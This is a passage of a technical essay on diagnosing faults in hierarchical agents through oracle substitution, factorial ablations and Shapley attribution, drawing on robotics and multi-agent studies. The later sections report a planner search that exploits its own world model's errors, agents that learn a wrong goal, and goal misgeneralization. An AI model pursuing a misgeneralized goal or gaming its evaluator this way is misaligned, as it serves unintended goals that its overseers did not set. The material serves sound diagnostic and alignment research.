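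In *PAIR*, Pyo, Kim and colleagues (2026) replaced each module in turn with an ideal one on a simulated household robot. The robot handles objects and operates appliances, pressing their buttons or sending them software commands. Its manager is a vision-language model, and its worker, π0.5, is a network trained on human demonstrations. Neither was trained with reinforcement learning, but the two are divided as in a hierarchical reinforcement learning agent, with the manager passing the worker one short instruction at a time.

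The ideal manager issued the correct instructions in the correct order, and the ideal worker was a set of scripted movements that always succeeded. When the manager named the wrong object or skipped a necessary step, the script either carried out the instruction as given or rejected it, and never added a corrective step. Pyo and colleagues measured progress, the average share of the correct plan that the robot completed before its first missed step.

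Without software commands, the ideal manager made no improvement, with progress at 6.6% for the actual manager and 6.3% for the ideal one. But with an ideal worker, the same vision-language model, now also able to send software commands, achieved only 34.1%, while the correct plan achieved 100%. The first comparison did not reveal the manager's errors because the worker was weak, so the robot seldom got far enough for a bad plan to matter.

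Conversely, a manager's habits can hide the worker's weakness. In the earlier example with two routes, a manager that has learned to send its worker along route B, the longer but easier one, will keep doing so after an engineer installs an ideal worker. The run still takes 9 steps, so the substitution shows no benefit, even though the manager learned the detour because the old worker was weak. The engineer would have to retrain the manager with the new worker to see the benefit.

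An ideal worker also doesn't ensure that the whole agent can be ideal. *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a room with two exits, where a worker can always reach either one but needs half of the available time. A shortcut takes only two steps but leads to one of the exits at random. Since both exits are equally good, the best policy takes the shortcut. A manager that has to specify one exit can't select the shortcut, so the agent loses about half the reward it could have earned. Measuring success with both modules ideal is therefore safer than assuming it would be 100%.

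### Four conditions instead of two

A full two-by-two experiment has four conditions: both modules actual, only the manager ideal, only the worker ideal, and both ideal. It shows whether the effect of repairing one module depends on the state of the other.

Suppose agent X succeeds 20% of the time, 90% with an ideal manager, 25% with an ideal worker, and 100% with both. Replacing the manager first raises success by 70 points (from 20% to 90%), and replacing it after the worker raises success by 75 points (from 25% to 100%), for an average of 72.5. Replacing the worker adds 5 points if done first and 10 if done second, for an average of 7.5, so the manager is the main problem in either order.

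Agent Y succeeds 40% of the time. Replacing either module with an ideal one raises this to 45%, and replacing both raises it to 95%. Each replacement therefore adds 5 percentage points if it is made first and 50 if it is made second.

| Agent | Both actual | Ideal manager | Ideal worker | Both ideal | Manager's repair, first / second | Worker's repair, first / second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
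| X (invented) | 20 | 90 | 25 | 100 | 70 / 75 | 5 / 10 |
| Y (invented) | 40 | 45 | 45 | 95 | 5 / 50 | 5 / 50 |
| Household robot with software commands | 9.2 | 24.2 | 34.1 | 100 | 15.0 / 65.9 | 24.9 / 75.8 |

If agent Y makes 100 runs, each repeated from the same starting state under all four conditions, then in the simplest case 40 succeed without replacing either module, 5 need only a better manager, 5 need only a better worker, 45 need both, and 5 fail even with both replaced. The 45 runs that need both are joint errors. Either module is enough to make them fail, so repairing one doesn't help until the engineer also repairs the other, and the failures can't be blamed on one module alone.

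The size of this effect, called the interaction, is

$$J(m^*, w^*) - J(m^*, w) - J(m, w^*) + J(m, w).$$

It is 5 points for agent X and 45 for agent Y. If it is zero, the order of repair makes no difference.

The household robot is closer to Y than to X. Its interaction is 50.9 points, more than half of its 90.8-point shortfall from the ideal. (Pyo and colleagues report 9.2% in one comparison and 9.6% in another for the robot with both actual modules, but the difference hardly affects the result.) Either module could look like a minor problem or the dominant one, depending on which the engineer repaired first.

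A large interaction is natural in long tasks because each step succeeds only if the manager chooses it correctly and the worker carries it out. If the two modules failed independently, the robot's progress would be roughly the product of its progress with each module ideal. That product is 34.1% × 24.2%, or about 8%, close to the measured 9.2%. For the other worker in the study, the same calculation gives 6%, against a measured 10%, so independence is only a rough description. Scoring progress up to the first missed step also adds to the interaction, since steps after the first failure by either module don't count.

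Changes within a single module can also interact. Caselli and colleagues tried making their PushT manager search for subgoals near those in the training runs, and making it plan all its subgoals at the start and stick to them. With the other settings the same, success was 35.3% with neither change, 34.7% with the restricted search, 42.0% with the fixed plan and 64.0% with both. The restricted search helped only when combined with the fixed plan, so an engineer who tested it alone would have discarded it.

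Without the fourth condition or the ideal worker, a diagnosis can be less certain than it looks. Suppose HIQL succeeds 20% of the time in some maze, 90% with oracle subgoals, and would succeed 100% of the time with both modules ideal. Its success rate with only an ideal worker is unknown. If that rate were 20%, repairing the manager would add 75 percentage points on average, and repairing the worker would add 5. If it were 100%, because an ideal worker somehow made up for the bad subgoals, the manager's average would be 35 and the worker's 45. The second case seems unlikely, because a worker that reaches bad subgoals more reliably should not usually do much better, but the published experiment does not rule it out.

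The missing test with an ideal worker matters less to an engineer who only wants to know what to fix next. Replacing HIQL's manager with an ideal one raised success by about 70 points using the existing worker, and the missing test would not change that result.

The interaction is also harder to measure than a single success rate because it combines the uncertainty of four success rates. With 100 runs per condition and success near 50%, each rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the interaction has a standard error of about 10. Using the same starting states in every condition usually reduces this error and also shows which runs needed both repairs.

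### Averaging over the order of repair

The average in these examples is a Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the members of a team. It considers every order in which the members could join, and gives each of them the average of what they add. An agent with two modules has only two possible orders, so the manager's share of the lost performance is

$$\beta_{\text{manager}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(m^*, w) - J(m, w)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(m^*, w^*) - J(m, w^*)\big].$$

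Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, analyse this rule for teams of cooperating agents, and the same mathematics applies to a manager and a worker. They restate a classic theorem that it is the only rule under which the shares add up to the whole loss, agents whose repairs add equal amounts get equal shares, and an agent's share depends only on the amounts its repair adds and never falls when those amounts rise.

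Under simpler rules, the modules' shares do not sum to the total loss. If an engineer assigns each module only the points its repair adds when made first, agent Y's modules get 5 points each, which leaves 45 of the 55 lost points unassigned. If each module gets the points its repair adds when made second, the shares total 100, not 55. Triantafyllou and colleagues likewise found that judging each agent by its own repair alone can assign very little blame when success requires coordination.

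The earlier dispute over the two routes was also about which module to repair first. The actual-worker standard gives the result of repairing the manager first, and the ideal-worker standard gives the result of repairing the worker first. Averaging the two results for route A gives Shapley values of 5.5 wasted steps for the manager and 10.5 for the worker.

Replacing a module with an ideal one only works if "ideal" means the best the module could do given the rest of the agent, as Triantafyllou and colleagues define it. If we replaced the manager with an oracle that always follows the shortest path, it would pick route A even for the actual worker, and we would wrongly conclude that the manager could not have helped the worker.

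More seriously, Triantafyllou and colleagues show that averaging can increase an agent's share of the blame when the agent switches to a policy that improves the team's result. Suppose the actual worker takes 10 steps on route A instead of 20, and everything else stays the same. A manager that picks A wastes 1 step by the actual-worker standard and 0 by the ideal-worker standard, so its share is the average, 0.5. If it switches to B, the run becomes one step shorter, but its share rises to 2.5 because it wastes 0 steps by the actual-worker standard and 5 by the ideal-worker standard.

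A Shapley value is therefore a poor training signal and a poor way to rank two managers. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a rule that avoids the problem, but it leaves some of the loss unassigned. The average can also obscure how much repairing one module would help. Agent Y's modules get 27.5 points each, but repairing either one alone would add only 5. A report on an agent should give all four success rates, because they are more useful than the average alone.

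### Whether the ideal subgoals were a fair test

All these calculations assume that the oracle does only the manager's job. But an oracle can make the worker's job easier than any real manager could. At the extreme, it always sets a subgoal one step away, which amounts to choosing the action. Almost any worker would then succeed, so every failure would appear to be the manager's fault.

HIQL's oracle was less extreme, but it chose subgoals by a different rule from the manager's. The manager's subgoals were meant to be a set number of steps ahead (25 for a simulated ant and 100 for a simulated humanoid, in the settings Ahn and colleagues analysed), while the oracle always chose the neighbouring cell. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the subgoals' distance rather than their direction.

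Subgoal spacing alone can have a very large effect on success. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) reports that, on a version of PushT, an agent planning over the same total distance succeeded 6% of the time with 25 closely spaced subgoals and 96% of the time with 5 widely spaced ones. More subgoals helped in Kingdom, where LAGO's success rate at a distance of 10 steps rose from 0% with one subgoal to 18% with two and 78% with five. Closer subgoals are easier for the worker to reach, but the manager has to plan more of them, which makes its search harder, so the best spacing depends on both modules.

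The control is to match the oracle's subgoals to the manager's in number and distance. Liu, Cui and Desingh (2026) did this in *PILOT* for a robot planner whose subgoals are images generated by a video model. They replaced the generated images with images from expert runs and kept the number of subgoals, the planning horizon and the search budget the same. Success rose by 10 points on short PushT tasks and by 30 on both medium and long ones. On LIBERO-10, a set of longer manipulation tasks, it rose from 60% to 88%. These gains are better evidence that the manager is at fault than gains measured with unmatched spacing. A complementary test keeps the manager's direction but moves its subgoals as close as the oracle's. If that alone restores most of the success, the manager's main fault was setting subgoals too far away.

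Oracles often have information that the agent lacks. Ahn and colleagues' oracle used the map of the maze, and Caselli and colleagues' used a recording of an expert on the way to the agent's goal. The ideal manager for the household robot read the simulator's state, which always showed whether the worker had finished a step, while the actual manager had to infer this from camera images. Part of the measured gap may come from this difference in information, and no manager with the actual manager's inputs could close that part.

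One control for privileged information is an oracle that sees only what the agent sees. If engineers cannot build one, they can install a better manager that uses the agent's ordinary inputs. Any gain is then a lower bound on how much the original manager reduced the agent's performance. Caselli and colleagues' best manager raised success on PushT from 38.7% to 64.0%, closing about three quarters of the gap to the success rate with the expert's subgoals. Most of that gap therefore did not depend on privileged information.

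The evidence for HIQL is similarly good. Ahn and colleagues changed how the manager's value function learns, and success in the largest humanoid maze rose from 12% to 92%. When the training data contained only short fragments of routes, success rose from 3% to 79% in the same maze, but only from 2% to 37% in the largest ant maze. They tuned the new version separately for each task and compared it with published results for the old one, so the two versions did not use an identical worker. Even so, improvements this large show that a manager without the map can supply much better subgoals.

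*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compared hand-made and learned subgoals in another robot experiment. Without subgoals, the planner never managed to pick up and place a cup or a box. With one intermediate target set by hand, it succeeded 80% of the time with either object. When a learned manager given only an image of the goal set the subgoals instead, the success rate was 70% with the cup and 60% with the box.

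A better manager that brings no improvement is much weaker evidence. In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (2026), a learned subgoal generator replaced a search for subgoals while the rest of the agent stayed fixed. Success rose from 35.3% to 71.1% in an ant maze and from 51.3% to 70.4% on a task with cubes, but stayed at 48.7% on PushT. The worker may have been the limit on PushT, or the new generator may have been no better than the search. *SCOPE* reports that subgoals designed by hand improved success in its crafting game by only 2% over those from a language model. The agent also learned from these subgoals, so the comparison does not isolate the manager's choices.

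An oracle can also make a worker look worse than it is. A worker learns to reach the kinds of subgoals it meets in training, and Levy and colleagues warn that a worker that hasn't practised reaching distant subgoals may act erratically when given them. The centre of a maze cell might be an ideal place to go, but if the subgoal also specifies an unfamiliar posture, the worker may fail for reasons unrelated to the route. The experiment would then attribute too many of the failures to the worker and too few to the manager.

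To control for this, the engineer can replace each ideal subgoal with the most similar state from the worker's training data. Caselli and colleagues' oracle was already close to this, since its subgoals came from recorded runs. Pyo and colleagues trained their worker on individual steps with matching instructions, so it had practised following the kind of instruction the ideal manager issued. The engineer can also compare how often the worker reaches the oracle's subgoals with how often it reaches familiar ones at the same distance. If it reaches 95% of the familiar subgoals but only 60% of the oracle's, the oracle is setting subgoals the worker never learned to reach, and the worker's failures are weak evidence of how it would perform with a good manager. The same comparison would strengthen a result such as *LADDER*'s, where the worker failed most episodes even with the true subgoals.

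Finally, an agent can sometimes do better with its own subgoals than with an oracle's. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, LAGO succeeded 55% of the time with its own subgoals and 46% with the oracle's at one intermediate distance. The difference is about as large as the combined standard error, so it may be due to chance. But the oracle's waypoints followed the shortest path, which may not be the easiest one for a particular worker. If the simulator is fast enough, an engineer can look for a better oracle by running the actual worker on many subgoals from the same saved state and keeping the subgoal that leads to success most often.

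## Recognising errors that no single module owns

The two-by-two experiment can show that an agent needs both modules repaired, but it doesn't show why. The modules may have adapted to each other's faults, the signal between them may leave out something the worker needs, or both may depend on the same incorrect representation of the scene. These problems can produce similar success rates but need different repairs.

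### Modules that have adapted to each other's faults

Suppose a robot's worker always ends up a metre to the right of its target. A manager trained with this worker learns to set subgoals a metre to the left of each doorway, and the robot gets through. Improving only one of the two modules then makes the robot miss the doorway. If an engineer installs a worker that walks straight to its target, the robot hits the wall on the left. If the engineer instead installs a manager that aims at the doorway, the old worker hits the wall on the right.

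Suppose the drift grows to two metres on a wet floor, and the robot hits the wall. Engineers could disagree over whether to blame the worker for drifting at all or the manager for not aiming further left. HIRO encourages the manager to compensate for the worker's drift, because it rewrites old subgoals to fit the current worker. Hierarchical Actor-Critic should produce less of this compensation, since it mostly trains the manager for an ideal worker.

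*Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* calls the general problem a coupling mismatch. Even when each level is well trained on its own, the planner may set subgoals the controller can't reach, or the controller may not be prepared for this planner's subgoals. In the paper's agent, the planner generates eight images of how the scene should look as the task progresses, and the controller moves a robot arm to match each in turn. Both first learned from human demonstrations. The main test, CALVIN, gives the agent five instructions in a row, such as moving a slider or lifting a block, and counts how many it completes before failing.

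The researchers then collected the agent's own successful runs and trained a second planner and a second controller on them, with the same amount of data as before. They tested all four planner-controller pairings.

| Planner learned from | Controller learned from | Tasks completed in a row (of 5) | All five completed (%) | Pixel distance between planned and reached images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
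| Human runs | Human runs | 2.69 | 29.0 | 12.30 |
| Agent's runs | Human runs | 2.45 | 24.4 | 11.42 |
| Human runs | Agent's runs | 2.86 | 33.4 | 12.76 |
| Agent's runs | Agent's runs | 2.89 | 34.7 | 12.56 |

With the old controller, the new planner's subgoals were easier to reach, but the agent completed fewer tasks. The paper attributes this to images leaving out details that matter, such as the angle at which the gripper should approach a block. The old controller had learned to fill in these details for subgoals taken from human runs, and the new planner's subgoals were different. A high reach rate is therefore not enough to show that two modules work well together.

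An engineer who tested the new planner alone would have rejected it, because the agent completed 0.24 fewer tasks with it. With the new controller already in place, the new planner added 0.03 tasks. The new controller added 0.17 tasks with the old planner and 0.44 with the new one. The new planner and the old controller were therefore mismatched, but most of the benefit came from adapting the controller.

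Oracle substitution would have ranked the two controllers in the wrong order. The new controller did better than the old one with either planner on the longer test, but on single tasks with subgoals taken from human runs, it succeeded 87.6% of the time and the old one 90.0%. After two more rounds of training on a growing set of runs, the controller succeeded 92.1% of the time with its own planner and 91.2% with the human subgoals. That difference is about one and a half standard errors, so it may be chance, but the supposedly ideal subgoals brought no large gain.

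A manager that has adapted to a weak worker can still benefit from a better one. The manager in *SCOPE* had adapted to its worker's weaknesses, but better-trained workers raised success. The gains grew as the worker improved, because a task requires several subgoals in succession.

*Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces the mismatch to the usual way of training both modules at once. The manager learns from the task reward and gets no direct feedback on which subgoals the worker can achieve, while the worker has to follow a manager whose subgoals keep changing. Keeping the worker's gradients out of the manager, as FuN does, helps to preserve the meaning of a subgoal but removes one way for the manager to learn the worker's limits.

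Modules that have adapted to each other do better together than with other partners. An engineer can test for this by saving copies of both modules at several points in training and swapping in copies from different points. If success drops after a swap, the engineer can briefly retrain the replacement's partner. A quick recovery suggests that the replacement was sound and the pair was mismatched. Swapping modules between separate training runs is riskier if the agent learns its own subgoal code, because the same code may mean different things in different runs.

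### When the subgoal code drops what the worker needs

Many managers send a short learned code instead of a full description of the target state. HIQL learns this code while training its value function, then freezes it and uses it in both modules. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a code can be perfect for estimating value and still useless for choosing actions.

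Their simplest example is an agent on a number line that can move one step left or right. The value of a state depends only on its distance from the goal, so a code that contains only the distance preserves the value exactly. But goals one step to the left and one step to the right then have the same code, so the worker has to guess which way to go.

Let $S$ be the state, $G$ the subgoal, $Z$ the code, $A$ the optimal action and $V$ the optimal value. The code is value-sufficient if

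$$\Delta_V = I(V; G \mid S, Z) = 0,$$

and action-sufficient if

$$\Delta_A = I(A; G \mid S, Z) = 0.$$

The quantity $I$ is conditional mutual information, so $\Delta_A$ measures how much information the full subgoal adds about the right action once the state and the code are known. On the number line, if left and right are equally likely, the distance code has a $\Delta_A$ of 1 bit because it gives no information about which way to go. A code with only the direction has a $\Delta_A$ of 0, although it is not value-sufficient.

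Hyeon and colleagues prove that the gap between the worker's policy and the optimal one is the sum of two terms:

$$\text{policy error} = \text{modelling error} + \Delta_A.$$

Policy error here is the average KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Better training can reduce the modelling error, but no worker can remove $\Delta_A$, because its input lacks the necessary information. $\Delta_A$ can remain even when the manager chose the right subgoal and the worker did as well as possible with the code it received.

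To check whether this matters for success, Hyeon and colleagues built a 4 × 4 grid in which an agent moves two coloured cubes. The grid is small enough to calculate $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_V$ exactly. Across many codes, success followed $\Delta_A$ much more closely than $\Delta_V$. A code containing only the directions to the goal did well, while one containing only the optimal value did badly.

They then compared codes on harder simulated tasks in which a robot arm arranges cubes. The agent was HIQL with Ahn and colleagues' improved value learning.

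| What the manager sends | Success with two cubes (%) | Success with three cubes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The full subgoal | 27 | 23 |
| A code trained to reconstruct the subgoal | 35 | 24 |
| A code trained with the value function | 26 | 16 |
| A code trained with the worker | 42 | 41 |

With four cubes, training the code with the worker instead of with the value function raised success from 1% to 28%. When the agent had only camera images, success on a cube task rose from 5% to 53%.

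The full subgoal contains everything the worker could need, but it did worse than the code trained with the worker. Hyeon and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant detail, which the manager also has to predict. A code can therefore hurt performance by omitting information the worker needs or by giving the manager too much to predict.

A lossy code can also mislead an engineer who uses oracle subgoals. Hyeon and colleagues gave workers subgoals that were true states a fixed number of steps ahead on an optimal route, encoded in each of the two ways. The worker that received the value-based code did far worse. Without the comparison, the worker itself would have looked weak, since its subgoals were ideal. The value function was not obviously at fault either, because its estimates rose reliably along the route.

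If the worker's failures cluster where different subgoals have nearly the same encoding, this suggests that the encoding omits information the worker needs. An engineer can search the training data for pairs of subgoals that need different actions from the same state, then check whether their encodings differ. Another test, which takes more compute, is to train a new worker on full subgoals and give both workers the same oracle subgoals. If the new worker does much better, the encoding probably left out something important.

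### When both modules share a misreading

A manager and worker can also fail together because they share a perception network. In FuN, for example, one network processes the image for both modules. If such a network misclassifies an open door as closed, the manager sets the subgoal of opening it, and the worker reaches for the handle in the wrong place.

Replacing only the manager or only the worker doesn't help. An ideal manager would set the subgoal of going through the doorway, but the worker would still stop because it detects a closed door. An ideal worker would detect that the door was open, but the manager would keep setting the subgoal of opening it. The agent has only one fault, which repairing the perception network would fix, but its results look like those of agent Y because success improves only when the engineer replaces both modules.

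When two modules' errors share a source, they coincide more often than chance would predict. If each module makes an error in 20% of runs, independent errors would coincide in about 4%, so a rate of 18% would suggest a common source. However, some situations are difficult for both modules for unrelated reasons, so the comparison should use runs that start from similar states.

The direct test is to give both modules the true state in place of the network's output and leave everything else unchanged. If both errors disappear, perception was the likely cause. This is harder when the modules accept only learned features, but the engineer can record the features from a clear view of the same scene and insert those instead.

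The closest experimental evidence comes from a driving system, not a hierarchical agent. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied a network that estimates depth from a pair of cameras and feeds two detectors, one for cars and one for pedestrians. They scored the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises missed objects and false alarms. With one type of detector, replacing the estimated depths with true ones raised the score from 39.9 to 68.1 for cars and from 34.4 to 55.2 for pedestrians. Someone who examined only the detectors could have concluded that the system had two weak modules, when much of the shortfall came from the depth estimates.

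Improving a shared network can make the whole system worse. Wu and colleagues trained a second depth network with a lower average error than the first (1.21 against 1.28) and retrained the detectors to use it. The car score fell to 38.8 and the pedestrian score to 27.6. With another type of detector, the car score also fell slightly, while the pedestrian score hardly changed.

The new network was more accurate at short range but less accurate at long range, where most of the cars were. The pedestrian result is odder, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the detector having also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier. When they trained it only on nearby ones, the new depth estimates raised its score from 30.5 to 34.2. So retraining the other modules after a repair may not be enough unless their training data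 also changes.

### Repairing an image-captioning system by hand

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gave an early general account of how to assign blame for errors in systems of learned components. Such components are usually partly right, and a later one may have adapted to an earlier one's mistakes. Older methods of fault diagnosis often assumed that each part either worked or was broken.

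One example is a system that writes captions for images. A detector lists words for what is in the image. A language model, which has no access to the image, turns the words into 500 candidate captions, and a reranker picks the one that seems to fit the image best. In one case, the final caption mentioned a blender that wasn't there. The detector had included the word with a low score, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence.

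Nushi and colleagues didn't have better components to install, so they paid people online to correct the existing components' outputs for 1,000 images. These workers fixed the detector's word lists, removed captions that were nonsensical or badly written, and chose the best caption from the reranker's top ten. The system then ran with the corrections, and people judged the final captions.

| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions (%) |
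|---|---|
| None | 57.8 |
| Detector | 68.0 |
| Language model | 59.3 |
| Reranker | 73.6 |
| All three | 86.9 |

The system's designers had expected improving the detector to help most, but correcting the reranker helped more. The three separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting everything, so on average the repairs barely interacted.

The averages don't show how components interact on individual images. One image showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the detector's list wrongly included "computer". Correcting the list made the caption worse, because the language model treated a teddy bear with glasses as unlikely and described a person instead. Across all the images, correcting only the detector's words for activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. That drop is small enough to be chance, so the teddy bear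 example is better evidence that a more accurate component can make the output worse.

### The cause of a failure and the best place to repair it

The reranker was the best place to repair the captioning system, but repairing it also removed errors it had not caused. A better reranker can avoid a bad caption produced by the detector and language model if there is a good one to choose instead. For about a fifth of the images, none of the top ten captions was satisfactory, so no reranker limited to those ten could have helped.

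A module is a cause of a failure if its output fell short of a stated standard and that shortfall contributed to the failure. The best place for a repair is where a change would improve the result most for the effort required. The drifting robot's worker causes it to miss doorways, but shifting the manager's subgoals further left may take much less effort than rebuilding the legs.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, found the same distinction in teams of language-model agents. They re-examined 29 failed runs from the Who&When benchmark and judged the labelled cause uncertain in 14. In five of those, the uncertainty came from coordination between agents. In one run, the orchestrator, which acts as the manager, told a web-browsing agent to click a control that did not exist. The browsing agent clicked an unrelated control instead of reporting the problem. Both agents could have behaved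 better, so blaming only one would be arbitrary.

Ma and colleagues' method edits the orchestrator's plan or instructions at a suspected step, then reruns the team from there. They found that several edits could each fix the same failed run. A successful edit therefore shows that a repair works at that step, but not that the failure had a single cause there. The method also edits only the orchestrator, so it can fix a run by working around another agent's weakness.

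Repairing one module is sometimes not enough. On one set of harder tasks, 58% of the edited attempts were inconclusive, often because an agent could not carry out the new instruction. The browsing agent had no tool for scrolling to the bottom of a page and handled PDF files badly. After Ma and colleagues fixed both problems, editing the orchestrator's messages made three previously inconclusive runs succeed. Rerunning those three with the new tools and the original messages would show whether both repairs were needed.

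Arguably, an engineer doesn't need to decide which module is to blame, because knowing about a joint error is still useful if the experiment shows which repair would be worthwhile. The captioning study supports this. Its most expensive set of corrections cost $1,850, and the results drew the designers' attention to a component they would otherwise have neglected.

But the ranking of repairs may not hold for real upgrades. The human corrections were much better than most upgrades would be, so Nushi and colleagues suggest also testing partial corrections. The ranking can also change after the first repair, as it did for the robot planner that was harmful with the old controller and slightly helpful with the new one. And an engineer who knows only that an error is joint still can't tell whether to retrain the modules together, change the subgoal code or improve perception.

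A repair can also raise an agent's success rate without removing the cause of the error. If a manager keeps sending its worker for useless keys, an engineer could program the worker to ignore those commands. The agent would waste less time, but the manager would still choose the keys, and any worker that followed its commands would make the same detours.

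## Finding out why the manager chose the wrong subgoal

Suppose an engineer has established that a manager keeps sending its worker for useless keys and that the worker is only following these subgoals. The repair depends on why the manager chooses the keys, which the subgoal log does not show. Most managers are single networks, so they contain no smaller modules to inspect.

At least four faults could produce the same subgoal:

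- The manager values the wrong outcome. Training rewarded it for opening chests, but it has learned to favour states in which the agent holds many keys.
- Its value estimates are noisy. They are right on average, but a random error ranks the key above the exit.
- Its model of the world is wrong. It predicts that the exit needs a key, although the exit is unlocked.
- Its search exploits the model. The model is accurate for ordinary plans, but a search through thousands of plans finds one, by way of the key, for which the model wrongly predicts a quick finish.

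The first is a fault in the manager's goal, and the other three are faults in its planning. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) explains why the distinction matters for repairs, using an agent with a learned transition model, which predicts the results of actions, and a learned reward model, which scores those results. Improving the transition model would probably make the agent more competent. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement could make matters worse by helping the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal. For example, a manager that values keys would use a better map to collect useless keys faster.

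One way to test this is to improve the manager's world model and change nothing else. If the detours stop, the model was probably the cause. If the agent makes the same detours more efficiently, the goal is more likely the cause. The test only works if the manager has a separate world model, and many don't.

### How distant goals mislead HIQL's manager

HIQL's manager is a single network with no world model to replace. Ahn and colleagues used oracle subgoals to trace most of HIQL's failures to this manager, then looked for the cause in the value function used to train it.

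The value function $V(s, g)$ estimates how good it is to be in state $s$ when the goal is $g$. The reward is −1 per step until the agent arrives, so states closer to the goal should have higher (less negative) values. The manager learns by selectively imitating recorded runs. For each stretch of $k$ steps in a recording, the training procedure calculates an advantage,

$$A = V(s_{t+k}, g) - V(s_t, g),$$

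and gives the stretch a weight of $e^{\beta A}$, where $\beta$ is a positive constant. A stretch that made progress should have a positive advantage and a weight above 1, so the manager learns to propose its end point as a subgoal. If errors in $V$ make the advantage negative, the manager learns to avoid a good subgoal. The opposite error teaches it to propose a bad one.

Ahn and colleagues call a value function order-consistent for two states on an optimal route if the later state has the higher value. The true difference between the two values shrinks quickly with distance from the goal because of discounting. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, moving from 50 steps away to 25 raises the true value by about 17, but moving from 500 steps away to 475 raises it by only 0.19. An error of 0.5 could reverse the sign of the second difference but not the first. The estimates also get noisier with distance, since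 HIQL learns each state's value from its own estimate for the next state.

Along near-optimal routes of 250 to 2,000 steps, the learned values closely matched the true ones near the goal but rose and fell irregularly further away. This also explains why the worker did well, since HIQL trains both modules with the same value function but the worker's targets are always close. Replacing the manager showed that it was the failing module, but the fault lay in the value function that both modules had learned from.

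The repair was to update the manager's values using the state $n$ steps later instead of the next state. With $n = 15$, a route of 1,500 steps becomes a chain of 100 jumps. Ahn and colleagues measured the result with an order consistency ratio, the share of state pairs $k$ steps apart on an optimal route whose values are in the right order. In a large ant maze with exploratory training data, the ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.97 and the success rate from 4% to 75%. In two humanoid mazes, the ratio rose from 0.76 to 0.89 and from 0.71 to 0.94. Raising the discount factor, which makes distant values shrink more slowly, did not help in the ant mazes they tested, so shrinking differences between values are not the whole explanation.

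The ratio does not fully explain success either. In the largest ant maze, where the repair raised success from 2% to 37%, the ratio was already 0.91 beforehand and rose only to 0.94, possibly because it covers only states on a few optimal routes and counts every pair equally. The manager also learns from stretches elsewhere in the maze, where an overvalued dead end would do harm without affecting the ratio. A few errors at one important junction could also make most runs fail. A low ratio is a good reason to suspect the value function, but the value function may still be at fault when the ratio is high.

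### A search that exploits its own model

The manager that Caselli and colleagues tested on PushT is easier to inspect because it has separate parts. Its world model predicts the state that will follow a macro-action, a short code for several consecutive movements. Its search samples many sequences of codes, keeps the best, samples again near those, and repeats. For goals 50 steps away, it samples 1,500 sequences in each of 40 rounds. The search scores a sequence only by how close the last predicted state is to the goal, but the worker receives the first predicted state as its subgoal, so the score doesn't measure whether the subgoal is sensible.

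Caselli and colleagues generated the model's forecasts for a two-subgoal plan in three ways and compared them with the states in an expert's recorded run.

| Macro-actions | Starting point of the second forecast | Error at the first subgoal | Error at the second subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the recording | The true state | 0.081 | 0.104 |
| From the recording | The model's first forecast | 0.081 | 0.216 |
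| Chosen by the search | The model's first forecast | 0.347 | 0.011 |

With the recorded macro-actions, the error grows when the second forecast builds on the first, as expected. With the search's own choices, the first error is more than four times as large as with the recorded macro-actions, while the second is about a twentieth as large. The second error falls to 0.011 because the search has found codes for which the model predicts a near-perfect ending, whether or not the robot could achieve it, and not because the model has become more accurate. The model predicts a worse ending for the expert's actions than for the search's choices, even though the expert's actions did lead to the final state. Caselli and colleagues conclude that the search finds plans that look good at the last step but give the worker poor subgoals on the way.

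The table alone does not prove this, because the expert's route may not be the only good one, and a subgoal far from the expert's intermediate state could still be useful. But when the researchers turned the search's subgoals back into images, the images looked blurred and the block had no clear position. The worker also reached these subgoals less reliably than it reached the expert's states.

The researchers then restricted the search to codes close to those of real movements in the training data. The best success rate without a fixed plan rose from 38.7% to 48.7% for goals 50 steps away and from 15.3% to 32.7% for goals 75 steps away. Because the world model, the worker and the scoring rule stayed the same, this is good evidence that the search was part of the problem.

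This is weaker evidence for the specific explanation about endings. The improvement at 50 steps came from a manager that planned only one subgoal at a time and so had no intermediate state to neglect. With two subgoals at that distance, the restriction changed success by no more than 6 points in either direction unless the manager also followed a fixed plan. But the restriction settings that more than doubled success on PushT at 75 steps reduced success on a task with cubes from 58.7% to 42.7%, perhaps because the restricted search missed useful plans.

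An engineer could reasonably call the PushT fault a world model error, since the search would have no errors to exploit if the model were accurate for every code. It helps to compare the model's errors on ordinary actions with its errors on the plans the search selects. If both are large, the model needs retraining. If only the errors on selected plans are large, as seems to be the case here, restricting the search may be an easier repair.

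### Whether either manager had the wrong goal

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define the term more strictly than Langosco and colleagues do. In the new situation, the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal, but its behavior must fit a different goal and not the intended one. An agent is capable if it would need only a little extra training to do the task well, compared with learning from scratch. For their examples, they also require that the task be non-trivial and that the agent achieve a nearly optimal score on it.

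In one experiment, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot. When the researchers paired it with a bot that used the wrong order, it showed goal misgeneralization. It skilfully followed that bot past every obstacle, although it could observe the negative rewards it was collecting. When they turned its view upside down instead, it showed capability misgeneralization and got stuck near the top of the map.

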